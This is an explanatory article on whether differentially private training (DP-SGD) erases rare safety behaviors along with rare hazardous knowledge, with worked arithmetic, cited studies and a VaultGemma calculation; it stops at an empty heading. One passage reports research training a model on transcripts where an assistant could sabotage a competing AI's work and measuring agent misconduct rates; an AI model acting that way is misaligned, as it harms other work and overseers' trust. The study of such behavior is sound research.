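# Does noise that erases rare training examples also erase rare safety behaviors?

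## The question and how training with clipping and noise works

Differentially private training limits how much any one training example can change a machine-learning model. The usual method, differentially private stochastic gradient descent (DP-SGD), clips each example's contribution to a fixed maximum size and adds random noise before every update. *Deep Learning with Differential Privacy* (Abadi, McMahan and colleagues, 2016) gave the method its standard form. The method was meant to protect privacy, so that someone who studies a trained model should not be able to work out whose records it was trained on. But the limit applies to every example regardless of content, so it affects AI safety in two opposite ways.

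Suppose that instructions for making a pathogen spread more easily appear in three documents out of billions. Noise might keep the model from learning them, so the finished model would lack the dangerous fact. Suppose also that a developer has written a dozen examples of what to do when someone asking for homework help mentions, halfway through, that they have swallowed a bottle of pills. The algorithm treats both cases alike, so noise might also keep the model from learning from those examples.

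The loss can be large. Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues (2026), in *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models*, trained GPT-2, a small, old language model, on invented facts and varied how often each fact appeared, from 1 to 60 times in each of 15 passes over the data. Without noise, the model learned facts that appeared once per pass. At a moderate noise setting, it learned only facts that appeared 60 times per pass, or 900 times in all, and at the two strongest settings it learned none of them. The test used only five facts at each frequency, so the exact thresholds won't apply to a large model. A behavior is also not quite like a fact, since other training may already teach part of it.

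### What a language model learns at each stage

A language model is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called parameters. For each training example, the loss measures how far the model's output is from the target. The gradient lists, for each parameter, how fast the loss would change if that parameter increased slightly. Moving the parameters against the gradient makes the model better at that example. A longer gradient changes the parameters more, and gradients tend to be long for examples on which the model does badly.

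Each training step draws a batch of examples at random, averages their gradients and uses the average to adjust the model slightly. Rare kinds of example make up little of any one batch. In *Differential Privacy Has Disparate Impact on Model Accuracy*, Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov (2019) found that DP-SGD reduces accuracy most for underrepresented groups. They cut the number of 8s in a set of about 55,000 handwritten digits to 500, so that a batch of 256 held two or three of them.

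Language models go through several stages of such training. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) across a large collection of text. Google trained VaultGemma, a one-billion-parameter model, with DP-SGD from the start, using a collection of 13 trillion tokens (Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues, 2025, *VaultGemma*). Fine-tuning continues the training on a much smaller, chosen set of text to fit the model to a task or a manner of responding. It may change all the parameters or only a small added set, as in several of the methods that Du, Liu and Cao (2025) compared in *Can Differentially Private Fine-tuning LLMs Protect Against Privacy Attacks?* In preference training, the model writes several responses, people or another model judge which is better, and further updates make the better kind more likely. Often a separate reward model first learns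 to imitate those judgments, and the language model then trains on its scores.

Hazardous knowledge, meaning knowledge that would materially help someone cause serious harm, comes mostly from pretraining, which supplies nearly all of the text a model is trained on. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, several companies released models with extra safeguards in 2025 because their tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop weapons.

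Safety behavior is conduct that developers train for to prevent harm, such as refusing a dangerous request or responding well to a person in crisis. Anthropic, for example, describes the values and behavior it intends for its Claude models in *Claude's Constitution* (2026). Most of the teaching comes after the main pretraining run. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes three sources: documents about the constitution and stories of well-behaved AIs, example conversations, and reinforcement learning, in which the model acts and a score rewards good conduct. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) train on similar documents in a separate stage, between pretraining and the fine-tuning that teaches conduct.

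The stage of training at which a developer adds noise therefore matters a great deal. Noise in fine-tuning comes too late to remove what a model learned in pretraining, as Sinha and colleagues point out for personal information. Ramesh and colleagues found no significant difference between noisy and noiseless fine-tuning in how accurately a model wrote about topics from its pretraining data. A developer who adds noise only in fine-tuning would keep the hazardous knowledge and put the safety behavior at risk, the opposite of what they want. Adding noise only in pretraining does roughly the reverse, although safety behavior taught later may still depend on concepts that the model learned poorly because of the noise.

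Preference training adds a choice about where to put the noise. Zhao, Januszewicz and Jung (2026) explain in *Reward-Driven Learning under Prompt-Level Differential Privacy* that one option is to train the reward model with noise, then optimize the language model against it without adding more. The privacy guarantee still holds, because later computation on a private result can't weaken it unless that computation uses the original data again. Another option is to add noise to the language model's own updates. If only the reward model is trained with noise, it could lose a rare judgment about how to answer someone in crisis, and the language model would then inherit the gap through training that looks ordinary.

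### The guarantee

Differential privacy is a property of the training procedure and not of any one finished model. Take two datasets, D and D′, that are identical except that one of them has one extra item. A randomized training procedure M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set S of possible models,

Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ.

Let S be the set of models that respond well to some particular emergency, and suppose that training without any example of it produces such a model one time in a hundred. At ε = 2, adding one example can raise that chance to at most about 7.4 in a hundred, since e² is about 7.4 and δ is tiny. At ε = 8, the bound exceeds 100 percent, so it sets no limit. The bound is only a maximum, so a large ε does not guarantee that the model will learn from a rare example. GPT-2 failed to learn the invented facts even at 60 appearances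 per pass, although ε was 13 in one of the two settings.

The pair (ε, δ) is the privacy budget. At ε = 0 the result would not depend on the data. *How to DP-fy ML* (2023) puts the usual ε in deep learning at 10 or below, and VaultGemma has an ε of 2. The same guide recommends a δ far below 1/n for a dataset of n items, because in the worst case each item has a probability δ of exposure and an attacker could expect to identify δn of them. The ε values in different papers are not always comparable, because some papers define D and D′ as differing by a swap of one item for another. Ponomareva, Xu and colleagues warn in *How to DP-fy Your Data* (2025) that, for the same ε, this guarantee is about twice as strong as one based on adding or removing an item.

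### One update, line by line

DP-SGD has two main settings. The clipping bound C is the greatest length that an example's gradient may have, and the noise multiplier σ is the standard deviation of the noise divided by C. One update then runs as follows:

1. Draw a batch, including each example independently with some small probability q.
2. Compute a separate gradient g for each example in the batch.
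3. Clip each one, replacing g with g · min(1, C/‖g‖), where ‖g‖ is the length of g. A gradient longer than C shrinks to length C and keeps its direction, while a shorter one stays as it is.
4. Add up the clipped gradients, add Gaussian noise with standard deviation σC to every entry of the sum, and divide by the expected batch size.
5. Move the parameters a small step against the result.

As an example, suppose a batch has three conversations, with C = 1 and σ = 1. The small talk has a gradient of length 0.5, the coding question has one of length 1, and the emergency with the pills, which the model handles badly, has one of length 10. To keep the arithmetic simple, the gradients point along different coordinates, so each column below gives the strength of one conversation's lesson in the averaged gradient. The noise in the last row is one possible draw: +0.4, −0.9 and −0.7.

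| Procedure | Small talk | Coding question | Emergency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary average | 0.17 | 0.33 | 3.33 |
| Average first, then clip the whole to length 1 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.99 |
| Clip each example to length 1, then average | 0.17 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| Clip each example, add noise, then average (DP-SGD) | 0.30 | 0.03 | 0.10 |

Clipping leaves the gradients from the small talk and the coding question unchanged and cuts the emergency's gradient to a tenth of its size. Noise with a typical size of 1 is then added to a signal of size 1. In this draw the noise cancels most of the signal, and in about one draw in six it would reverse the signal's direction. If a hundred conversations in the batch had pulled in the same direction as the emergency, their clipped gradients would have added up to 100, while the noise would have stayed the same size. Private training therefore favors very large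 batches. VaultGemma's batches held about 518,000 text sequences on average, with σ at about 0.61, over 100,000 updates.

An accounting method converts σ, q and the number of updates into an ε for a chosen δ. The calculation doesn't use C, because the noise grows in proportion to it. Better accounting can also lower ε without any change in the training. For 10,000 updates with σ = 4, q = 0.01 and δ = 10⁻⁵, Abadi and colleagues report an ε of about 9.34 using an older theorem and about 1.26 using their own method, with identical noise. Judging the danger to a rare safety behavior therefore requires σ, C and the batch size as well as ε.

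Two other procedures are easily confused with DP-SGD. The first is ordinary gradient clipping, which many developers use for reasons unrelated to privacy. They usually clip after averaging, as in the table's second row. This shortens the whole step, but the emergency example still supplies nearly all of its direction. Because this clipping doesn't limit any single example's share of the update, there is little reason to expect it to reduce the influence of rare examples as DP-SGD does.

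The other procedure, which Abadi and colleagues considered and rejected, adds noise to the finished weights. Nobody has a tight general account of how the final parameters depend on each training example, so the noise would have to cover the worst case, and that much noise would ruin the model. Less noise would leave the model usable but would not provide the privacy guarantee. It would also act differently from DP-SGD, because each example would already have had its full effect on training, and the noise would disturb everything the weights encode, including what the model learned from common examples. An experiment that perturbs finished weights is therefore weak evidence about what DP-SGD does to rare behavior.

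### What counts as one item

The definition speaks of one extra item, and someone has to decide what an item is. This is the unit of privacy, and DP-SGD protects whatever unit it clips. For VaultGemma the unit is a sequence of 1,024 tokens, which may contain several short documents or a piece of a long one. Some documents entered the training mixture as many as seven times, and each repeat counted as a separate unit. A dangerous passage in such a document could pull on the model up to seven times as hard as the guarantee for one sequence might suggest. (A weaker guarantee, group privacy, covers several units taken together.)

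Larger units are common where one person contributes many records. Ponomareva and colleagues favor treating all of a user's data as one unit where possible, since something like a bank account number may appear in many of that person's messages. In their work on reinforcement learning, Zhao and colleagues treat a prompt and all the responses the model generates to it as one unit. If they clipped each response separately, a prompt with eight responses could move the model eight times as far as the bound C allows.

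The choice of unit can cause problems for safety behavior. Suppose one specialist writes all forty demonstrations of how to respond to a caller with a particular medical emergency. They count as forty contributions if the unit is a conversation, but as only one if the unit is the author. In the second case, clipping limits the forty together to the same maximum length as a single remark from anyone else.

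### Three kinds of rarity

People call an example rare for different reasons. The training data may contain few examples like it. Its content may have little in common with other examples in its category, even if the category is large. Or the situation it shows may seldom come up when people use the model.

Google PAIR's interactive explainer *Can a Model Be Differentially Private and Fair?* uses handwritten digits to illustrate unusual content. The training set has plenty of 3s, but a few look more like a 2 or a 9. Even a little privacy protection makes a model stop classifying those as 3s, while it still recognizes more typical 3s under much stronger protection. Similarly, a thousand examples of refusing dangerous requests may include only two in which the request is hidden in a bedtime story, and counting refusals would not reveal how rare such examples are.

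DP-SGD acts only on the training data, so how often a situation arises in use matters only where the data reflect it, and often they don't. Kutasov and colleagues trained a Claude model on about 10,000 transcripts in which the assistant has a strong goal and an unethical way to reach it, such as sabotaging a competing AI's work. Users will hardly ever set up such a situation, but it was the norm in that dataset. Other situations are common in use but rare in training. When Anthropic trained Claude 4, nearly all of its reinforcement learning for harmlessness consisted of chat without software tools, although models were by then constantly calling tools as agents. Adding tool definitions to those exercises, even when the user's request didn't require them, substantially reduced misconduct in tests of agents.

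In the same experiments, the number of examples did not by itself predict how much behavior improved. Training on the 10,000 transcripts, which closely resembled the test scenarios, lowered the rate of misconduct only from 22 to 15 percent. Training on 3 million tokens in which users ask for advice about their own ethical dilemmas worked as well as training on 85 million tokens of improved transcripts that resembled the test. Kutasov and colleagues did not study noise, but their result suggests that a model may learn a safety behavior with few examples of its own mostly from plentiful training data that looks quite different. Noise would then be less likely to erase that behavior than the number of its own examples suggests.

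## Why clipping and noise cost rare examples most

A model can do without a rare example if the rest of its training data teaches the same thing. Feldman (2019), in *Does Learning Require Memorization?*, proposed a way to measure how much a model depends on one example. Train the model many times on the full dataset and many times with example i left out, and compare how often it gets i right:

mem(i) = Pr[i correct after training with i] − Pr[i correct after training without i].

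Suppose models trained without the conversation about the swallowed pills respond well to it 20 percent of the time, and models trained with it do so 90 percent of the time. The conversation's memorization score is then 0.7. Feldman counts an example as memorized when its score passes a fixed threshold, such as 0.5. Memorized in this sense means that the model gets the example right because it was in the training data, even if the model can't recite it.

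A score near zero can mean that the other examples are enough for the model to get this one right, or that the model fails whether or not it trains on the example. Private training lowers scores, which is harmless where the other examples are enough but hurts the model's performance where they aren't.

### When one example is worth learning

Feldman argues that on long-tailed data even the best possible learner has to memorize. Statisticians have traditionally treated memorization as a fault, since a model that fits every odd example may do worse on new ones.

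In this argument, each category is a mixture of subpopulations. Photos of birds, for example, include many species, seen close up, in foliage or against the sky. A few subpopulations are common and many are rare, so a dataset of n examples will contain many of the rare ones exactly once. Some of these single examples come from subpopulations that make up roughly one in n of all future cases, and learning from them improves the model on those cases. Others are flukes that will hardly ever come up again. The learner can't distinguish the two kinds from a single example, so the best policy is to memorize both, because memorizing a fluke does little harm while ignoring a useful example leads to errors on its whole subpopulation.

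Feldman's main theorem puts a price on failing to do so. In the simplest case,

expected error ≥ lowest achievable error + τ₁ · (expected number of once-seen examples the learner gets wrong),

where τ₁ is the share of future cases that a subpopulation seen once can be expected to account for. Feldman works this out for 50,000 examples drawn from 50,000 subpopulations that follow Zipf's law, under which the tenth most common is a tenth as frequent as the most common. Each once-seen example that the learner fails to fit then adds at least 0.47/n to its error. About 17 percent of the examples appear once, and a learner that does not fit them ends up about 7 percentage points worse than the best one. If no subpopulation had a frequency near 1/n, the cost would be negligible.

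The result depends on two conditions. The rest of the data must not already reveal the right answer, and learning one example must improve the model on others like it. Feldman shows that the second condition holds for some simple classifiers and expects it to hold for deep networks. He also reports some direct evidence from later experiments with Chiyuan Zhang, which found many pairs of similar-looking, unusual images, one in the training set and one in the test set. Removing the training image made the model much worse on the matching test image and hardly affected anything else.

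The theorem probably understates the loss for safety behavior because it counts every error equally. Mishandling an emergency that comes up once in ten million conversations adds almost nothing to the total error. A developer who judged private training by average accuracy might therefore not notice that the model had lost the right response to that emergency.

### What the guarantee itself rules out

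The definition of differential privacy limits the memorization score. With ten equally likely answers, a model that never saw an example gets it right 10 percent of the time. At ε = 1, training on the example can raise that to at most about 27 percent, so the score, which is the difference between the two rates, cannot exceed about 0.17.

Sanyal, Hu and Yang (2022), in *How unfair is private learning?*, extended the argument to subpopulations that appear several times. Under group privacy, k examples together can change the probability of an outcome by a factor of at most about e^(kε), which is below 2 when k is less than 0.69/ε. They proved that below this count, if δ is small and other subpopulations do not help predict the answer, any private learner will often be wrong. With ten equally likely answers, it is wrong more than 30 percent of the time.

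They illustrate the effect of repetition with a very simple private learner. It flips each yes-or-no label with probability 0.475, which gives ε = 0.1, and then takes a majority vote within each subpopulation. A subpopulation seen once gets the wrong label 47.5 percent of the time, compared with at most 5 percent for one seen more than 6,000 times.

At ε = 0.1, the theorem covers subpopulations with fewer than six examples, but at ε = 1 the threshold rounds down to zero and the theorem covers none. Deep learning mostly uses values of ε above 1, so the privacy guarantee alone cannot explain why models do worse on rare examples at those values. The explanation has to come from how DP-SGD achieves the guarantee.

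### Clipping and noise, apart and together

Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov tested clipping and noise separately on handwritten digits, with the number of 8s reduced to 500. They chose 8 because the ordinary model misclassified it most often, and compared it with 2, which the model rarely confused with 8. The network had 431,000 parameters and trained for 60 passes over the data. With C = 1 and σ = 0.8, the private run had an ε of 6.23.

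| Training | Accuracy on 8 | Length of the 8s' average gradient before clipping |
|---|---|---|
| Neither clipping nor noise | 97% | 12 at first, below 1 after 10 passes |
| Clipping only | 93% | 116 at first, below 20 after 50 passes |
| Noise only | 93% | High at first, then drops quickly |
| Both (DP-SGD) | 77% | Reaches 170, still 110 after 60 passes |

With both, accuracy on the digit 2 was still 98 percent, against 99 percent in ordinary training.

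In ordinary training, the 8s start with gradients about four times as long as those of the other digits. These long gradients change the model quickly, and after ten passes there is little left to correct. Clipping alone slows this down because it limits each 8's gradient to a length of at most 1. Without noise to obscure them, these small contributions add up over many passes, and the model mostly learns the digit. Noise alone also does little damage, and Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov conjecture that this is because the unclipped gradients, at lengths above 20, are large enough to overcome it.

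DP-SGD removes both ways of coping with rarity. It clips each example's gradient to a length of at most 1, so the two or three 8s in a batch have a combined gradient no longer than two or three. It then adds noise with a standard deviation of 0.8 to the gradient for every parameter. Each of the other digits has about 28 images in the same batch, with the same amount of noise. The model keeps misclassifying 8s, so their gradients stay long, but clipping shortens a gradient of length 110 by about 99 percent. When training ends, the model is still far from a good solution for the 8s.

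Training for longer did not close the gap. Larger batches narrowed it but also raised ε. When Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov left only 50 examples of the digit 8 in the data, the private model could not learn that digit at any ε below 10.

They found that rare groups also lost more accuracy in tasks other than handwriting recognition. A private classifier of faces lost more accuracy on darker-skinned people, who appeared in 500 of its 30,000 training images, than on lighter-skinned people. A private classifier of tweets lost far more accuracy on African-American English, with 1,000 examples, than on Standard American English, with 60,000.

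### Theory from 2026

Two papers from early 2026 derive this pattern mathematically for very small networks. One of them, *Understanding the Impact of Differentially Private Training on Memorization of Long-Tailed Data* (Zhang, Xie and colleagues, 2026), models each example as two parts, a signal that every member of the class shares and a component that looks like noise but varies in a way typical of the class. A network can recognize ordinary examples by the shared signal, but where that signal is weak, it has to rely on patterns memorized from individual examples.

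Let ‖u‖ be the strength of a class's shared signal and ‖A‖ the strength of its other patterns. The paper defines the clipping factor of the class as Λ = C/(‖u‖ + ‖A‖), which is small for classes that tend to produce long gradients. It then bounds the training loss by the sum of two terms. One shrinks toward zero as training goes on. The other remains:

remaining loss ≤ constant · (σC/B) · (‖u‖ + ‖A‖) / (Λ · p · ‖u‖²).

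Here B is the batch size, p is the class's share of the training data, and σC/B is the size of the noise in the averaged gradient. Cutting the 8s from 5,851 to 500 reduced their share by a factor of about eleven, so with everything else fixed this bound becomes about eleven times as large. Extra training doesn't help, because the term doesn't shrink with the number of updates. If ε is fixed, more updates make it larger, because each update then needs more noise.

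Noise also does more harm to memorized patterns than to shared signals. In the bound on test error for long-tailed examples, the noise is multiplied by roughly the square root of the number of input dimensions, a factor missing from the corresponding noise term for a shared signal. Zhang and colleagues tested this prediction at ε = 8 on MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10 (small photos in ten categories). Accuracy was nearly the same on typical and unusual test images without privacy, but clearly lower on the unusual ones with DP-SGD.

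Xu and Chen (2026), in *Differential Privacy in Two-Layer Networks*, express the contest between signal and noise as a single number. The feature-to-noise ratio F is the strength of the feature that identifies a group divided by the size of the noise, or ‖u‖/(σC/B). With p now standing for the group's share of the data, and Λ again for a clipping factor, the part of the test loss due to privacy satisfies

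privacy loss ≤ constant / (Λ · p · F).

So a group does badly if it is small, if clipping greatly shortens its gradients, or if its identifying feature is faint. An upper bound can't show that a loss will occur, but Xu and Chen also prove a lower bound on the expected loss. Apart from a correction that shrinks as the dataset grows, the lower bound also rises as p or F falls.

This applies within a class as well as between classes. Xu and Chen found that most of the digits their private model misread were badly written. They also shrank the digits within their frames to make the identifying feature fainter, and accuracy fell from 97 to 86 percent. This drop is weaker evidence, because shrunken digits are harder for any model to read.

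Their analysis also suggests that accuracy can hold steady for a while as noise accumulates and then drop sharply, even though the loss rises smoothly, because each classification is either right or wrong. If safety behavior works similarly, a model that passes a test at one noise setting could fail it at a slightly higher one.

C cancels out of both bounds because it appears in both the noise and Λ. Raising C lets a rare example contribute more but adds noise in proportion, so as long as clipping affects the gradients, changing C alone should not keep noise from erasing a rare group's contribution.

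These theorems cover much simpler settings than language models. Both papers study two-layer networks in which only one layer learns, and both assume that the identifying features of different classes don't overlap. They also assume that batch size grows in proportion to the dataset, whereas a VaultGemma batch held only about 0.004 percent of the available sequences. The experiments use artificial data and small images. The formulas show which quantities matter and in which direction, but a developer can't use them to work out how many examples of an emergency would be enough.

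### Common groups that lose and rare groups that don't

The smaller group would always lose more if rarity alone decided the outcome. Xu, Du and Wu (2020) repeated the digit experiment in *Removing Disparate Impact of Differentially Private Stochastic Gradient Descent on Model Accuracy*, then trained simple income classifiers on two census datasets, Adult and Dutch. They used an ε of 6.55 for the digits, 3.1 for Adult and 2.66 for Dutch.

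| Group | Examples | Accuracy without DP | Accuracy with DP | Points lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digit 2 | 5,958 | 99.0% | 92.0% | 7.1 |
| Digit 8 | 500 | 92.9% | 24.9% | 68.1 |
| Adult, men | 30,527 | 76.1% | 68.7% | 7.4 |
| Adult, women | 14,695 | 91.2% | 88.4% | 2.8 |
| Dutch, men | 30,273 | 80.1% | 64.8% | 15.3 |
| Dutch, women | 30,147 | 77.4% | 72.8% | 4.7 |

Xu and colleagues found the same pattern in the digits, but accuracy on the 8s fell further, to 25 percent, compared with the 77 percent Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov had measured at nearly the same ε. One difference is that Xu and colleagues used a learning rate (the size of each step) a fifth as large. The size of the drop in accuracy therefore depends heavily on the training settings, and neither figure would carry over to another model.

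Group size alone doesn't explain the census results. Men outnumber women two to one in Adult, yet they lost more than twice as much accuracy. In Dutch the two groups are almost equal in size, and men lost three times as much as women, although the ordinary model had been more accurate on men. So the group that was already worse off doesn't always lose more. In both datasets the men had much longer gradients during private training. Xu and colleagues conclude that long gradients directly cause the unequal loss, and that small group size is one of several things that make gradients long.

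Private training doesn't reduce accuracy on every rare group. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov trained a private model to sort 60,000 nature photos into eight broad classes, the largest of which, birds, had more than 20,000 images. Accuracy fell sharply on most of the smaller classes. Reptiles were also among the less common classes, but both the private model and the ordinary one recognized them well. The paper doesn't explain why. The network had already trained on ImageNet, a large public collection of photos, so it may have learned most of what it needed to recognize reptiles before private training began.

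Sanyal and colleagues came closest to a controlled test of group size. They divided CelebA, a collection of about 160,000 training photos of celebrities, into small subpopulations by combining eleven yes-or-no attributes, then repeated this with a different eleven. The two divisions produced subpopulations of very similar sizes, but private training hurt the small ones badly only under the first. Size can't explain this difference, and they leave its cause as an open question.

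A broader retest also had mixed results. Demelius, Kowald and colleagues (2025), in *Private and Fair Machine Learning*, compared private and ordinary training on six datasets at ε = 5. DP-SGD widened the accuracy gap between groups on four of them. One of the other two was an employment dataset they had split by whether people had difficulty seeing, because this made the groups very unequal in size. There the accuracy gap did not grow significantly, but the gap in how well the model ranked employed people above others did grow, so a test that uses only one measure can miss the damage.

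A small performance gap between common and rare groups can also be a bad sign. Sanyal and colleagues prove that under extremely strict privacy the gap can shrink because the model begins to fail on the common groups too, and they observed this on CIFAR-10. For a safety behavior, a developer needs to know how often the model responds well in the rare situation, and the gap doesn't measure that.

### Three things that predict the loss

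In these results, how much clipping and noise harm learning from rare examples seems to depend on the number of examples, the length of their gradients and how much they agree with the rest of the data. The results all come from classification and word prediction, so applying them to safety behavior is an inference.

The number of examples matters because clipped gradients that point in the same direction add up within a batch, while the noise stays the same size. Xu and colleagues show that the error due to noise for any group falls in proportion to the group's size within the batch.

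Gradient length matters because clipping removes the most from the examples the model handles worst. But the lengths recorded during private training are partly a result of the failure they are used to explain. The 8s kept their long gradients because the model never learned them, and Xu and colleagues likewise point to the men's gradients in the private runs. Gradients measured early in training, or in an ordinary run, are a better way to predict which groups will lose accuracy. In the ordinary run, the 8s already had a gradient length of 12, compared with less than 3.

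Agreement, meaning how far other examples push the model in the same direction, is the hardest of the three to measure. *Disparate Impact in Differential Privacy from Gradient Misalignment* (Esipova et al., 2022) identifies a change in the gradient's direction as the most important cause of unequal loss. In the earlier example with three conversations, the average gradient pointed almost entirely toward the emergency before clipping. Clipping each gradient to length 1 turns that average by about 42 degrees, toward the small talk and the coding question, so the model takes a step that suits the majority even before any noise is added.

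Esipova and colleagues also tested a version of DP-SGD that shrinks all gradients by the same factor, which preserves the direction of their average, and the gaps between groups narrowed. Demelius and colleagues later found that this version helped on only some datasets. The change in direction is probably an important part of what causes the gaps, but not all of it.

Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov also saw the effect of agreement in language. They trained a model to predict the next word in the posts of 80,000 Reddit users, clipping each user's whole contribution. The private and ordinary models had similar overall accuracy, but the private one used fewer distinct words and did worse on users with moderately large vocabularies. Their explanation is that simple posts produce small updates that aren't clipped and that point in the same direction as other users' updates, so their combined effect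 remains despite the noise. More complex posts produce large updates, which clipping shrinks and noise then obscures.

A rare safety behavior could survive the noise if more common examples push the model in a similar direction. Suppose a batch contains one example of responding to an overdose and a hundred ordinary conversations in which the assistant notices that someone is upset. With C = 1 and σ = 1, the overdose example's clipped gradient has length 1, and the noise in that direction has a typical size of 1. If each ordinary conversation contributes even 0.1 in the same direction, together they add 10, so the behavior would probably survive.

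The same arithmetic is dangerous for exceptions to a common rule. Suppose instead that the hundred conversations teach the assistant to keep helping with homework, and the rare example teaches it to stop because the student has mentioned swallowing pills. If each of the hundred has a gradient of length 0.1 pointing directly against the rare example's, their sum has length 10. Without clipping, a rare gradient of length 10 would cancel that sum. Clipping shortens it to 1, so the model moves toward continuing with the homework. Many rare safety behaviors are exceptions of this kind, so they may be more vulnerable than the number of their examples suggests.

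## Estimating how many examples a behavior needs

A developer can use a training plan to estimate, before training anything, whether a model could learn a rare safety behavior despite the noise. The estimate compares how far the examples that teach the behavior can push the model with how far the noise is likely to push it along the same direction. A low result is a serious warning, but a high one is much less informative, because models have failed to learn digits and made-up facts for which the result was comfortably high.

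The estimate has four steps:

1. Describe one behavior narrowly enough that a reader could tell whether an example teaches it. "Refusing dangerous requests" is too broad, while "interrupting homework help when the student mentions swallowing pills" is about right.
2. Count the units that teach it, and call the number n.
3. Take from the plan the chance q that a unit enters any one batch, the number of updates T and the noise multiplier σ.
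4. Estimate how well the units' gradients agree in direction, and call this ρ.

The count in step 2 has to use the plan's unit of privacy and be made after all data processing. If two emergency conversations end up in the same 1,024-token sequence, DP-SGD clips them together, so they count as one example. If a long conversation is split across two sequences, the student's message may end up in one and the good response in the other, and the model then learns little from either. Repeated copies count separately when the plan treats them as separate units.

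### Comparing the push with the noise

Let ρ be the average component of an example's clipped gradient along the direction the behavior's examples share, as a fraction of the clipping bound C. Then ρ is 1 if every gradient reaches the clipping bound and they all point the same way, and 0 if the gradients share no direction.

On average, n·q of the examples appear in each batch, so together they push the model by n·q·ρ·C per update and by n·q·ρ·C·T over the whole run. The noise in the same direction has a standard deviation of σC per update. It is drawn afresh each time and partly cancels itself, so after T updates its typical size is σC·√T. Dividing the push by the noise gives

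ratio = n · q · ρ · √T / σ.

The clipping bound cancels out of the ratio of push to noise. A constant learning rate also cancels out, because it multiplies the push and the noise equally. A learning rate that falls steadily to zero lowers the ratio by about 13 percent.

The formula ignores sampling noise, the randomness in which other examples land in each batch. *Scaling Laws for Differentially Private Language Models* (2025) supports this simplification, since the added noise typically outweighs sampling noise for the model as a whole. Sampling noise could still matter more in a direction that many common examples also affect.

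Adding ordinary data dilutes rare examples when the number of passes over the data is fixed. If a developer makes the dataset ten times larger without adding examples of the behavior, and keeps the batch size and σ the same, each example is ten times less likely to enter a given batch. The number of updates also grows tenfold, so the ratio falls by about two thirds.

A developer can't estimate how many examples a behavior needs from ε alone. *Empirical Privacy Variance* (2025) reports that models fine-tuned from the same starting point on the same data, with the same (ε, δ), can memorize very different amounts when their training settings differ.

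### The calculation for VaultGemma

Google published enough detail about VaultGemma to work the formula through.

| Setting | Value |
|---|---|
| Parameters | 1 billion |
| Training data | 13 trillion tokens |
| Unit of privacy | Sequence of 1,024 tokens |
| Expected batch size | 517,989 sequences |
| Updates (T) | 100,000 |
| Noise multiplier (σ) | 0.614 |
| Privacy budget | ε = 2, δ = 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰ |

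Dividing 13 trillion tokens into sequences of 1,024 gives about 12.7 billion sequences, so any one sequence has a chance of about 1 in 24,500 of entering a given batch. Over 100,000 updates, it enters about four batches and can push the model by about 4C in total. The noise in the same direction has a typical size of 0.614 · √100,000 · C, or about 194C. The push from one sequence is therefore about 0.02 times the noise, and it takes about 50 sequences pushing in exactly the same direction to match the noise.

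This is a rough calculation from the published settings, and Google gives no such figure. It assumes that the 13 trillion tokens fill the sequences exactly once. To illustrate a ratio of 1, suppose that the noise alone would give the model a 50 percent chance of responding well. One sequence would raise that chance to about 51 percent, and 50 sequences to about 85 percent.

Real examples of a behavior never agree fully. The number of sequences needed to match the noise rises to about 480 at ρ = 0.1 and to nearly 5,000 at ρ = 0.01.

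### Measuring agreement and counting the other data

A developer can measure ρ on a model from an ordinary training run. They compute the gradient for each example of the behavior and clip it to length C. They then take the dot product of every pair of different examples' clipped gradients, average the results, divide by C² and take the square root. For instance, if the average divided by C² is 0.04, ρ is 0.2. Pairing an example with itself would inflate the result, because a gradient is perfectly aligned with itself. A dozen examples make only 66 pairs, so the estimate will be rough. Gradients also change direction during training, so it's worth repeating the measurement at several points in the run.

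The same formula can include the other data that pushes for or against the behavior. An invented fine-tuning plan has 200,000 conversations, batches of 2,000, 500 updates and σ = 1. One fully agreeing conversation has a ratio of 0.01 · √500, or about 0.22. Twelve examples of the student with the pills, at ρ = 0.3, together have a ratio of only 0.8.

If the plan also includes 400 conversations in which the assistant notices that someone is upset, each pushing in the same direction by 0.05C, they add another 4.5 and the behavior looks much safer. But 20,000 ordinary homework conversations that each push the other way by only 0.001C would cancel that 4.5. A developer who counts only the twelve may therefore overestimate or underestimate how safe the behavior is from being erased.

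### Why a high ratio does not ensure learning

Private training lowered accuracy on the handwritten 8s by 20 percentage points, even though they pass this test easily. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov's settings come to about 12,800 updates, which gives their 500 examples of the digit a ratio of about 330 with full agreement and 33 at ρ = 0.1. With only 50 examples, the private model could not learn the digit at all, although the ratio at the same settings would be about 33 with full agreement.

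Part of the explanation is that other training examples, as well as the noise, can counteract the rare ones. In VaultGemma's training, one of the 50 sequences would appear about once every 490 updates, while every batch held about 518,000 other sequences. If the gradients of those others pushed the opposite way by an average of just four billionths of C, they would cancel the 50 completely. In ordinary training, the 50 could outweigh this opposition if their gradients were long enough, but clipping limits the length of each gradient.

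The factor √T also overstates how much additional updates help. It assumes that the examples' gradients stay the same size throughout training, but an example's gradient shrinks as the model gets better at it, while the noise stays constant. In the analysis by Zhang and colleagues, each update strengthens the memory of a rare pattern in proportion to how unsure the model still is of the right answer. More updates may then only maintain the behavior against new noise rather than strengthen it.

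Finally, the ratio covers only one direction, but DP-SGD adds noise in all of them. With d trained parameters, the noise in one update has a typical length of σC·√d. The digit network had 431,000 parameters, so that length was about 525C, while the 256 gradients in a batch could add up to at most 256C. Noise in the other directions can still harm a behavior, because the behavior depends on the rest of the model working. An assistant can't respond well to the student with the pills if noise has damaged its ability to understand the message.

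VaultGemma fares much better. The same formula gives a noise length of about 19,000C per update, compared with up to 518,000C from the batch. Much of the noise probably falls in directions that hardly affect what a model does, so these lengths shouldn't be taken as measures of damage, but they show how different two private training runs can be. They also show the benefit of a large batch, for which Google used 2,048 chips and accumulated gradients over 64 rounds per update.

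### Invented facts in GPT-2

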